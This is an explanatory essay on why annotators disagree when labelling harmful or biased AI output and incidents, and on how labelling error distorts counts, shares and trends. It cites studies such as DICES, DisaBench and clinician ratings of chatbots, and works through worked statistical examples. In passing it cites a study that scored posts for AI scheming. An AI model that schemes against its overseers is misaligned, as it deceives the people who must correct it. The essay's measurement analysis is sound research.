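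The hardest cases may be those without an identifiable victim. Incident 348 in the AI Incident Database concerns reports that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues find it unclear whether these viewers suffered any direct harm, but they see a considerable danger to society. An annotator who counts political polarisation as a harm would probably include the incident, while one who looks for an injured person would not.

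Better instructions can solve only some of these problems. CSET designed its taxonomy partly to reduce variation between annotators, and repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and process. Paeth and colleagues report that this helped but didn't eliminate the variation, in part because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. Instructions also can't supply missing facts. To handle this uncertainty, annotators using another taxonomy in the database, which covers technical causes, mark each cause as known or potential, save the passages they relied on, and write down their reasoning. A later annotator can then see whether a disagreement is about the facts or the category.

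### Did CSET measure agreement?

CSET's labels could provide a much larger test of agreement, because two people classified every incident independently. CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Neither Paeth and colleagues' paper nor the taxonomy's page includes an agreement coefficient.

An outside researcher may be able to calculate an agreement rate. The AI Incident Database has separate taxonomy pages for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, so it should be possible to match two annotators' labels for the same incident and see, for example, how often they agreed that tangible harm had occurred.

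The result might overstate agreement, however, because CSET's labels went through peer review before publication and annotators may have changed some of their answers in response. A proper test would need the labels from before the review. The researcher would also have to decide how to treat "maybe", an option in many fields that annotators could choose, for instance, when they couldn't tell whether a system was AI or ordinary automation. The labels would also be of little help with severity, which CSET left for future versions of its harm framework.

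### How much do these results support?

The table lists the results from lowest to highest, with the Jaccard index at the end because it is on a different footing.

| Study | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Severity of imagined harms | 989 harms | 3 | Weighted kappa 0.09 |
| Wang and colleagues | Likelihood of imagined harms | 989 harms | 3 | Weighted kappa 0.14 |
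| MIT | Severity for ten types of harm | 10 incidents (100 scores) | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT | EU AI Act risk tier | 10 incidents | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to add a worst-case flag | 150 incidents | 2 | Kappa 0.58 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 150 incidents | 2 | Alpha 0.67 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Scheming score out of nine | 52 chosen posts | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.70 |
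| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category | 150 incidents | 2 | Alpha 0.73 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Technical root cause | 31 failures | 2 | Kappa 0.89 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Free-form tags for security incidents | 5 incidents | 3 | Jaccard index 0.71 |

The order is only a rough guide, since the studies used different coefficients, scales and ways of choosing items. For incident databases, Jiao and colleagues' test deserves the most weight, because it has the largest sample of real incidents and drew it at random. A rough 95% interval for their harm-category alpha is 0.64 to 0.82. At that level of agreement, large differences are probably reliable, such as the one between their 475 incidents of harm to representation and dignity and their 85 of physical harm. The difference between those 475 and the 409 with psychological harm is much less reliable, especially since cases like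 Almendralejo could go in either category.

There is far less evidence on severity, only ten incidents and a collection of harms that never happened. Agreement was low in both, so there is little reason to assume that two people would give an incident the same severity score. But a larger test with clearer instructions could find much higher agreement, so 0.31 is not an established level of agreement for AI severity ratings.

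The agreement figures have weaknesses that adding more incidents would not fix. Most of them measure agreement between just two people, and a different pair might agree more or less often. Nearly all the annotators were specialists, and in several studies they belonged to the team that had developed the categories. They knew what the categories were supposed to mean, even where the written definitions were vague. People who have only the written definitions would probably agree less.

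These studies also report a single figure for each kind of label, without separating older incidents from newer ones. An alpha of 0.73 could be an average of 0.80 for incidents from 2019 and 0.65 for incidents from 2025, if newer products such as companion chatbots are harder to classify. Such a difference could matter more than the average for a claim about trends.

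## Why do people disagree about harmful or biased AI output?

Annotators who label a chatbot's reply can read all of it, while those who label incidents depend on what journalists found out. The annotators who label replies still disagree, often more than Jiao and colleagues' annotators did about incidents involving children.

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested how three language models treat people with disabilities. One test message came from a user who felt unsafe leaving the house and asked for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. Both annotators assigned to the reply labelled it harmful. Kim and colleagues explain that a long list of dangers feeds the anxiety of someone with agoraphobia.

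Two other annotators could easily have disagreed about the list. One of them might have made a mistake. They might have imagined different users, since the message doesn't mention agoraphobia. They might have seen the same amount of harm but scored it differently. Or they might hold different views on whether a chatbot should give an anxious adult what they ask for.

### Slips and changes of mind

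An annotator in a hurry might label the list unsafe because it mentions muggings and car crashes, or because the user sounds distressed, even though the task is to judge the reply.

Some of the best data on such mistakes come from Google's DICES dataset. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US judge the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most labelling projects use only three to five annotators per conversation. Aroyo and colleagues discarded the work of 19 annotators who had, for example, rushed or given every conversation the same label.

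Other mistakes are harder to spot. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) approximated each DICES annotator's labels with a set of simple rules, then compared them with rules that approximated the labels of Google's safety experts. Some annotators had misunderstood what they were supposed to label and consistently marked a reply unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded well.

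Researchers can also ask the same person to label the same text twice. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people labeled 96 short texts as hateful or not hateful, then labeled them again at least two weeks later. The same person gave the same answer both times in 74.5% of cases (kappa 0.49), while two different people gave the same answer in 64.2% of cases.

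These figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from inconsistency. Suppose that each time annotator A sees a particular text, there is a fixed chance *a* that A will call it hateful, and that the chance for annotator B is *b*. Then:

chance that A and B disagree = average chance that each disagrees with themselves + (a − b)²

The last term is the lasting difference between people. On average, people changed their own answers on 25.5% of texts and disagreed with each other on 35.8%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about 70% of the disagreement between people, and lasting differences for about 30%. The share due to inconsistency would be higher if some people remembered their first answers and repeated them.

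*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found something similar for offensive language. Its 16 annotators agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3% of the time. By that measure, inconsistency accounts for about 80% of the disagreement between annotators. The researchers deliberately chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so the share could be different for ordinary texts. Neither study used AI output, and inconsistency isn't always carelessness, since even a careful person could waver over the list of dangers.

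### Missing context

The user who asked for the list did not say why. The list could worsen someone's agoraphobia, but someone whose former partner has threatened them might need it to plan a safe journey. Annotators have to guess who the user is, and their guesses may differ.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, then interviewed the psychiatrists. One said that the risk depends on how isolated users are, whom they might consult and what they will do next. A single message rarely reveals any of this. Even a full conversation can be hard to interpret because, as OpenAI points out, signs of risk may be subtle and spread across many messages.

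Agreement also depends on who might be harmed. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, annotators scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately. Their agreement was 0.66 for harm to others and 0.57 for harm to themselves, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the question is only whether an image is harmful, some annotators may judge the harm to themselves and others the harm to the public.

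Annotators can also disagree because their instructions have gaps. Some DICES annotators marked a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to a harmful remark, or if it asked a friendly follow-up question. Google's experts labelled such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues think the annotators had a point, because the policy didn't make clear how to treat either case.

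These studies show that annotators lack information, but not how much of their disagreement would disappear if they had it.

### Different use of the same scale

Two annotators could agree that a message is somewhat harmful, yet one could rate it 2 out of 5 and the other 4. In Kim and colleagues' study, four annotators rated how harmful each of 175 test messages was. The most lenient annotator's median rating was 2 and the harshest annotator's was 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (correlation 0.99). With a severity cut-off of 3, a typical message would count as harmful for the harshest annotator but not for the most lenient.

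The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed even more in how they used the scale for how clear a reply was about the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while another spread their scores across 3, 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance.

A negative alpha could mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders, but it can also arise when annotators use different parts of the scale. If one annotator gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any reply above another.

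The interviews suggest that the strict and lenient psychiatrists differed in their standards as well as their scoring habits. The strict one gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help. If scoring habits were the only cause of disagreement, researchers could correct for them by comparing each score with that annotator's average, but they can't tell from scores alone whether an annotator is a harsh marker or has a stricter standard.

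### Different values and experience

The psychiatrists also had different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and another worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The first might object to the list of dangers, while the second might think refusing to help would drive the user away.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the strict psychiatrist had a coherent outlook, because this person gave the lowest quality scores and also saw the most potential harm. But the paper describes the harm scales in two incompatible ways. In one passage, 5 is the best score on every scale, and in another, a higher harm score means more harm. The strict psychiatrist's average severity score was 4.73. If 5 is the best score, this psychiatrist saw the least harm. That reading seems more plausible, because the other implies that nearly every reply from four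 mainstream models was close to the worst possible. The interviews are still good evidence of different values, but the harm scores may not fit the claim of a coherent outlook.

Political and racial attitudes also affect labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people in the US rate 15 social media posts, five of which were prejudiced against Black people. Annotators who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs tended to rate those five posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found an association in the same direction.

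Personal experience also affects ratings. Kim and colleagues' annotators all had experience of disability, and each gave their highest ratings to the categories closest to their own. Someone who has lived with agoraphobia may therefore see more harm in the list than a wheelchair user does. Age can make a difference too. In one DICES conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot changed the subject to Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues found that Millennials considered the chatbot's reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

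But knowing who the annotators are doesn't make their labels easy to predict. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 messages to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Features of the messages, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Individuals may still differ a lot in ways that these traits don't capture. A company that keeps the same mix of ages and genders each year could therefore still end up with stricter annotators.

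### How much do clinicians agree?

Mental health is a good test of whether expertise resolves disagreement, because three recent studies asked clinicians to judge chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages about suicide, psychosis, emotional reliance on AI and similar problems. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

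OpenAI describes this agreement as "fair", but the percentages don't account for chance. If the clinicians considered half of the replies undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered only a fifth undesirable, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

Clinicians in another study agreed with each other more. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians from a team of six judged each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user to human help.

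| Study | What clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether each reply was desirable | 71–77% |
| Bentley and colleagues | Five aspects of safety, with four possible labels for each | Alpha 0.77 (about 83% agreement between pairs) |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight aspects of safety and quality, each scored from 1 to 5 | Alpha from −0.20 to 0.21 |

The gap between the last two studies is probably due mainly to the questions. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, including whether the chatbot asked clearly and directly about suicidal thoughts. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of each score and a 90-minute training session, but had to judge broader qualities such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. Bentley and colleagues also gave their clinicians feedback after every 30 conversations. All six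 clinicians worked for the same company, so they may have started with more similar views.

Bentley and colleagues also settled in advance a question that divided the psychiatrists. Under the rules on their form, a chatbot that fails to remind users it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. Clinicians can apply this rule consistently even if they think it is too lenient.

Agreement between annotators can also depend on which chatbot they are judging. During practice, Bentley and colleagues' clinicians were less consistent on chatbots that gave longer, more complex replies. The psychiatrists' disagreement about the limits of AI was greatest for GPT-5. An agreement figure for last year's chatbot may therefore not apply to this year's, even with the same annotators. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools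 keep changing.

### Is "biased" harder to judge than "harmful"?

Annotators who label bias may be answering different questions. In DICES, they judged whether a conversation contained "unfair bias", defined as inciting hatred against an individual or group. Sap and colleagues asked how racist a post was. Kim and colleagues looked for subtler problems, including pity, ignoring a disability when it matters ("erasure"), and giving a worse answer after a user mentions a disability. In one of their examples, a Deaf user asks about careers and gets a list of jobs that Deaf people can do. This reply doesn't incite hatred, so it could count as biased under Kim and colleagues' definition but not under the one in DICES.

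Some kinds of bias are much harder to agree on than physical harm. In a study by Kim and colleagues, two annotators labelled each of 525 replies as harmful or safe, and their average kappa was 0.31. Kappa was only 0.09 for replies to messages designed to test for pity and 0.18 for erasure, though these figures are very uncertain because each comes from only about 30 replies. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, so not every kind of bias is harder to judge than physical danger.

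Agreement on hate speech, a common kind of toxicity label, was about as low, with an average kappa of 0.29 between two people in the study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran. The comparison is weak because those annotators labeled different texts and had much less expertise.

Sap and colleagues' results allow a better comparison of toxicity and bias labels, because the same people rated the same posts for both offensiveness and racism. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate posts that were prejudiced against Black people as less offensive (correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). More conservative annotators also tended to give these posts lower ratings for offensiveness (−0.37) and racism (−0.44). Bias labels therefore depended slightly more on annotators' beliefs than toxicity labels did, although beliefs strongly affected both.

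### Should researchers remove disagreement or keep it?

Some researchers treat disagreement as error. They can point out that annotators often contradict themselves, which means that many conflicting labels don't reflect conflicting principles. Bentley and colleagues' results suggest that specific questions and training can produce high agreement even on a sensitive subject. Companies also have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and counting harmful replies requires a yes or no for each one. The count would have no clear meaning if every annotator used their own definition of harm.

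Others think removing disagreement destroys information. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is 3, a score neither believes in. Jafari and colleagues argue that such averages erase legitimate clinical philosophies. Oesterling and colleagues similarly object that majority votes can silence a minority who see a real problem. If only one annotator in five knows how a list of dangers affects someone with agoraphobia, the other four can outvote the person best placed to judge.

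Both sides are right about some disagreements. If an annotator labelled the wrong message, that label can be discarded, but training can't settle a disagreement between psychiatrists who hold different values. It is hard to tell which kind a disagreement is. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues asked two researchers to judge whether texts were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers' agreement on these possible explanations for disagreement ranged from almost none to moderate, depending on the task (kappa 0.02 to 0.47).

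To measure a trend, researchers need a fixed rule for turning labels into a number, but they don't have to claim that it is the only correct rule. If they also publish each annotator's labels, anyone who prefers a different rule can recalculate the trend.

### What happens to a trend when the annotators change?

If groups of annotators have different standards, a trend can appear just because one group replaces another. In DICES, Google's safety experts and the majority of ordinary annotators disagreed about 34% of conversations. The experts alone considered 30% of all conversations unsafe, and the majority alone considered 4% unsafe, so the experts' unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher. A company that used ordinary annotators one year and experts the next could report a large rise in unsafe replies from a chatbot that hadn't changed.

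Smaller changes can matter too, especially if researchers use a majority vote. Suppose that a chatbot gives the same 100 replies in two different years. Everyone considers 20 of them biased, and only people in group X consider another 20 biased. Five annotators label every reply, and between the two years someone from outside group X replaces an annotator who belongs to it.

| | First year | Second year |
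|---|---|---|
| Annotators from group X | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Individual labels that say "biased" | 32% | 28% |
| Replies labelled "biased" by majority vote | 40% | 20% |

The measured rate of bias halves because one annotator left. The individual labels changed only slightly, and they would show that the annotators had split three to two on 20 replies. Someone who saw only the majority labels would not know this and might conclude that the chatbot had improved.

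Majority votes help with inconsistency. When Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran repeated their hate speech task, the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, compared with 74.5% for individual labels. But the same people labelled the texts both times, so this doesn't show that a different group would have chosen the same labels.

Giving one person the final say makes a trend depend even more on who that person is. Kim and colleagues' annotators disagreed about 143 of the 525 replies, and a fifth person labelled 57 of those harmful, which made the overall harm rate 23.6%. The rate would have been 12.8% if the fifth person had judged all the disputed replies safe, and 40% if they had judged them all harmful. The three models ranked in the same order whether the fifth person's decisions were used or the disputed replies were left out. Comparing models that the same people judge together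 is therefore more reliable than comparing years in which different people settled the disputes.

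## What does labelling error do to a count, a share and a trend?

Keeping the same annotators from year to year avoids one kind of false trend, but even consistent annotators miss some true cases and add some false ones, and these errors rarely cancel out. Their effect on a trend depends on the annotators' sensitivity (Se, the share of true cases they catch) and specificity (Sp, the share of non-cases they correctly leave out).

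Suppose annotators check 1,000 incidents for discrimination, and 20 of them (2%) really involve it. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the annotators catch 16 of the 20. With a specificity of 0.97, they wrongly label 3% of the other 980, or about 29. They therefore report 45 cases, or 4.5%, which is more than double the true share. Nearly two-thirds of the reported cases are false positives.

If p is the prevalence (the true share) and q is the observed share, then:

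q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the true cases that annotators catch, and the second is the false positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to work out how a language model's mistakes affect Pinterest's daily estimates of how much harmful content its users see. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it to allow for mistakes by the classifier that labels the models' answers.

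For a subjective harm such as bias, someone must first choose the reference labels that define a "true case". The same annotators could have a specificity of 0.97 against one panel of experts and 0.90 against another.

### When the error rates stay the same

The equation can also be written as a fixed amount plus a multiple of the true share:

q = (1 − Sp) + p(Se + Sp − 1)

With stable error, the fixed amount is the same in both periods and disappears when one observed share is subtracted from the other:

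observed change = true change × (Se + Sp − 1)

In the discrimination example, the multiplier is 0.80 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.77. If the true share doubles from 2% to 4%, the observed share rises from 4.5% to 6.1%, an increase of only 34%. The observed share still moves in the right direction whenever the multiplier is positive, which means that annotators are more likely to apply the label to a true case than to a non-case. If the multiplier is zero, the labels are unrelated to the harm and the observed share stays the same. If it is negative, the observed share falls as the true share rises.

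False positives cause the shortfall in growth. If the annotators produced no false positives (a specificity of 1) but still missed a fifth of true cases, they would report 1.6% and then 3.2%. Both figures are too low, but the share still doubles. With a specificity of 0.97, they would report discrimination in 3% of incidents even if none involved it. A policy that ended discrimination would therefore appear to have cut it by only a third, from 4.5% to 3%.

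An accurate total in one year doesn't guarantee an accurate trend. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested language models as annotators of hate speech, and one of them, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, the same share as in the reference labels. But Zephyr had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors cancelled out only because of how common hateful tweets were in the set. If the true share fell to 20% and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label about 33% as hateful.

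### Counts can go the wrong way

If error rates stay the same, the measured share moves in the same direction as the true share, but the measured count may not move in the same direction as the true count. The number of false positives depends on how many incidents annotators check, which tends to grow as journalists write more about AI. In the invented example below, sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.97 in both years.

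| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents checked | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| True cases of discrimination | 20 | 10 |
| True cases caught | 16 | 8 |
| False positives | 29 | 60 |
| Cases reported | 45 | 68 |

The true number of cases halves, but the reported number rises by half. The reported share falls from 4.5% to 3.4%. Anyone who publishes a count of a rare harm should therefore also publish how many incidents annotators checked.

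### When the error rates change

Labelling error that changes over time can also create a false trend in a share. If specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.94 while the true share stays at 2%, the observed share rises from 4.5% to 7.5%. That rise is almost twice as large as the one a real doubling of the share would produce if the error rates stayed constant.

| | True share | Se | Sp | Observed share |
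|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 4.5% |
| Second year: harm doubles, same error | 4% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 6.1% |
| Second year: same harm, more false positives | 2% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 7.5% |
| Second year: harm doubles, fewer false positives | 4% | 0.80 | 0.985 | 4.6% |

The last row may be the most worrying. Annotators who have become more careful hide a doubling of the harm almost completely.

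A fall in specificity of only 1.6 percentage points, or about 15 extra mistakes among the 980 incidents without the harm, would produce the same observed share of 6.1% as a real doubling. Changes in sensitivity matter much less for a harm this rare, because there are only 20 true cases to catch or miss. Even a rise from 0.80 to 1 would add only 0.4 points to the observed share.

Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the error rates in each year as well as the observed shares. Testing the annotators in only one year would not provide those rates.

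### Why rare harms suffer most

The table below shows what happens when the true share doubles from different starting points, with sensitivity still 0.80 and specificity still 0.97.

| True share | Observed share | Observed growth | False positives among first-year labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1% | 3.4% to 3.8% | 11% | 88% |
| 2% to 4% | 4.5% to 6.1% | 34% | 65% |
| 10% to 20% | 10.7% to 18.4% | 72% | 25% |
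| 25% to 50% | 22.3% to 41.5% | 87% | 10% |

The annotators are equally good in every row. But when a harm is rare, there are many more non-cases to mislabel than true cases to label correctly. This makes claims about severe harm less reliable, because the most severe categories are usually the rarest.

Dobi and colleagues give an example at the scale of social media platforms. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the estimated share of violations is 90% too high. Missed cases can't distort the estimate as much in relative terms, because missing one in ten lowers it by at most a tenth. Pinterest's team therefore treats sudden rises in its figures as suspect until someone has checked the labels.

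The equation implies that a small observed share limits how high the false-positive rate can be. In Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of AI scheming, 895 of 183,420 posts (0.49%) scored 5 or more. If the annotator had wrongly given such scores to 3% of ordinary posts, more than 5,000 posts would have scored that high. The small share therefore shows that specificity is high, but a false-positive rate of 0.49% could still have produced all 895 even if none of the posts showed scheming.

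### What kappa can and can't reveal

Many studies have no reference labels and report kappa instead of sensitivity and specificity, so it would help if kappa showed how distorted a trend is. Under simple assumptions, kappa has an exact relationship to the error rates.

Suppose two annotators have the same error rates, and their mistakes are independent: when one of them gets an incident wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. The chance that both say "yes" is then p·Se² + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)². Each says "yes" to a share q of incidents, so by chance alone they would both say "yes" to q² of them. Subtracting q² leaves p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)². For two annotators who say "yes" equally often, kappa is that difference divided by q(1 − q):

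κ = (Se + Sp − 1)² · p(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)]

If annotators have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, kappa is about 0.61 when half of the incidents involve discrimination and 0.27 when 2% do. Landis and Koch would call the first "substantial" and the second "fair", although the annotators are equally accurate in both cases. Thompson and Walter (1988) therefore recommend testing reliability where the category is about as common as it will be in real use.

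Even then, the same kappa can go with very different trends. When the true share is 2%, the annotators above have a kappa of 0.27, and so does a stricter pair who never label a non-case as a case but catch only 27% of true cases. If the true share then doubles, the stricter pair's figure rises from 0.5% to 1.1%, which is far too low but shows the doubling correctly. The other pair's figure rises from 4.5% to 6.1%, an increase of only about a third.

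Kim and colleagues' study of how chatbots treat people with disabilities shows how uncertain the share of harmful replies can be. Two annotators labelled each of the 525 replies. They agreed that 67 were harmful and 315 were safe, and disagreed about the other 143. Assume that both annotators of a reply had the same error rates and made mistakes independently. If they never called a safe reply harmful but missed about half of the harmful ones, 55% of the replies were harmful. If they caught every harmful reply but wrongly labelled 18% of the safe ones, only 10% were harmful. Both explanations fit the agreement data perfectly, as does any share in between.

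Comparing kappa between years doesn't show how wrong a trend is, because kappa also depends on how common the harm is. In the discrimination example, if the harm really doubles and the annotators' error rates stay the same, kappa rises from 0.27 to 0.40. If specificity falls to 0.94 and the harm doesn't change, kappa falls to 0.16. A large drop in kappa is a good reason to check the labels, but it could also mean that the harm has become rarer.

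### Severity cut-offs and overlapping categories

On a severity scale, an annotator can be off by one point or several, so a single pair of error rates doesn't describe all the mistakes. But once a cut-off is chosen, every incident is either above or below it, and the same equation applies. False positives tend to come from just below the cut-off. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, content the language model wrongly labels as a violation is usually borderline and rarely harmless.

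Most incident data contain many more mild incidents than severe ones, so even errors that are equally likely in both directions will raise the severe total. The invented example below uses a cut-off of 3 for severe incidents and assumes that annotators score 10% of incidents one point too high and 10% one point too low, except that no incident can score below 1.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
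| Incidents with a true score of 1 | 800 | 650 |
| True score of 2 | 150 | 300 |
| True score of 3 | 40 | 40 |
| True score of 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Truly 3 or above | 50 | 50 |
| Scored 3 or above | 61 | 76 |

In the first year, annotators move 15 incidents up from 2 to 3 and only four down from 3 to 2, so they report 61 severe incidents instead of 50. In the second year, more incidents have a true score of 2, and annotators move 30 of them up to 3. The reported number of severe incidents rises by a quarter, although the true number has not changed and annotators are as likely as before to misjudge each kind of incident.

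Specificity for the question "is this 3 or above?" has nevertheless fallen from 98.4% to 96.8%, because more of the non-cases are borderline. Error can therefore change over time even if the annotators do not. A higher cut-off does not help. With a cut-off of 4, the first year's figure would be 13 instead of 10, which is a larger relative error.

Labelling error distorts average severity less in this example. The true average rises from 1.26 to 1.41, and the observed average from 1.34 to 1.48. The observed rise is only slightly too small because most of the errors in opposite directions cancel out. An average still has the other problems described earlier, such as the unclear meaning of a score of 1, but labelling error affects it less than a count of incidents near a cut-off.

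Mislabelling one harm type can also create a false trend in another. Suppose annotators label 10% of fraud incidents as disinformation and make no other mistakes. If fraud grows from 20% to 40% of all incidents while the true share of disinformation stays at 5%, the observed share of disinformation rises from 7% to 9%. A researcher who sees two categories grow together should check whether annotators confuse them before looking for a common cause.

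### More annotators or more incidents?

If annotators' mistakes are independent, having more of them label each incident greatly reduces error. With three annotators and a majority vote, the final label is wrong only if at least two make the same mistake on an incident. Sensitivity rises from 0.80 to about 0.90, and the false-positive rate falls from 3% to less than 0.3%. The observed share would then be 2.1% when the true share is 2%, and 3.8% when it is 4%.

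Annotators often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they have read the same ambiguous rule or misleading article. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* that people who rate the same patients tend to give correlated ratings, and that earlier simulations of agreement had treated those ratings as independent.

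Shared mistakes also raise kappa. If the correlation between two annotators' mistakes is 0.5, kappa in the 2% example rises from 0.27 to 0.63, but the observed share is still 4.5%. If all the annotators make the same mistakes, a majority vote doesn't correct any of them.

Labelling more incidents reduces sampling error but doesn't correct labelling error. With 1,000 incidents, the 95% confidence interval around the observed 4.5% runs from about 3.2% to 5.8%. With 100,000, it runs from 4.4% to 4.7%. Neither interval includes the true share of 2%. Large samples also make false trends look more convincing. With 1,000 incidents in each year, the false rise from 4.5% to 7.5% would pass a standard test of statistical significance. Dobi and colleagues found that mistakes in applying the rules, along with changes in the mix of topics, often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and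 that adding labels doesn't help when the quality of decisions is the problem.

Large samples reduce the effect of random differences between annotators. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* compared English hospital trusts by having doctors review patients' records. Agreement on individual patients was generally low, but the averages for each trust, based on 50 records per group, were much more reliable. Random harshness and leniency largely average out. Averaging makes it easier to compare trusts whose records are reviewed in the same way, but it can't remove an error that all the reviewers make.

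### Preventable deaths in hospitals

Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone counted AI incidents. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year. Estimates like this depend on doctors reading the records of patients who died and judging whether better care would have saved them. Editors make the same kind of judgement when they ask whether a harm would have happened without AI.

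Doctors who review the same death often disagree about whether it was preventable. Kobewka (2016), in *Preventable Deaths at Acute Care Hospitals*, reports that kappa in such studies is usually between 0.2 and 0.3. The results also depend heavily on how the doctors' opinions are combined. In one study that Kobewka describes, 27% of deaths counted as preventable if two of three doctors had to agree, and 14% if all three did. In another, the rate of preventable injuries from medical care ranged from 0.8% to 32.3% of admissions, depending on how confident reviewers had to be and how many had to agree.

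In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer tested how much disagreement between reviewers affects estimates of preventable deaths. They collected 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. Doctors rated how preventable each death was on a five-point scale and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the patient would have survived with optimal care. Before adjustment, the estimate was that 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive. According to Kobewka, this fell to 1.3% after Hayward and Hofer adjusted for the reviewers' poor agreement and for a few very high ratings that greatly raised the average.

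Hayward and Hofer's best-known figure, 0.5%, is lower still, but it is the share of patients who would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health. That is a narrower measure, so only the fall from 6% to 1.3% shows the effect of adjusting the ratings.

The individual reviews help to explain the fall. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reported in 2001 that in almost every case where one doctor blamed an error for a death, most of the other reviewers disagreed. False positives for a rare event would look like these isolated "yes" labels. Kobewka illustrates the problem using the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, which would find a disease in 10.8% of people if only 1% had it.

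Lucian Leape, who had co-written one of the main earlier studies, disputed the result in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). He objected that the patients were elderly veterans who did not represent hospital patients in general, that only 62 of the deaths had more than one review, and that Hayward and Hofer had not assigned reviewers at random. Two Harvard statisticians he consulted also thought that some of the calculations, including an average based on log-odds, had pushed the estimate down.

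That last objection matters, because an average based on log-odds gives less weight to one high rating among several low ones. Suppose three doctors put the chance of survival at 1% and a fourth puts it at 50%. The ordinary average is 13%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 3%. The lower figure is better if the fourth doctor was mistaken, but not if that doctor noticed something the others missed. We can't tell which happened from the reviews alone, so the size of Hayward and Hofer's adjustment is less certain than it appears from the figure of 1.3%.

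Another of Leape's arguments is weaker. Leape noted that the unadjusted 6% was close to the earlier study's 8%, and took this as confirmation. But both studies relied on doctors' reading of records. If doctors in both tended to see preventable deaths where there were none, the two studies would agree and both be too high.

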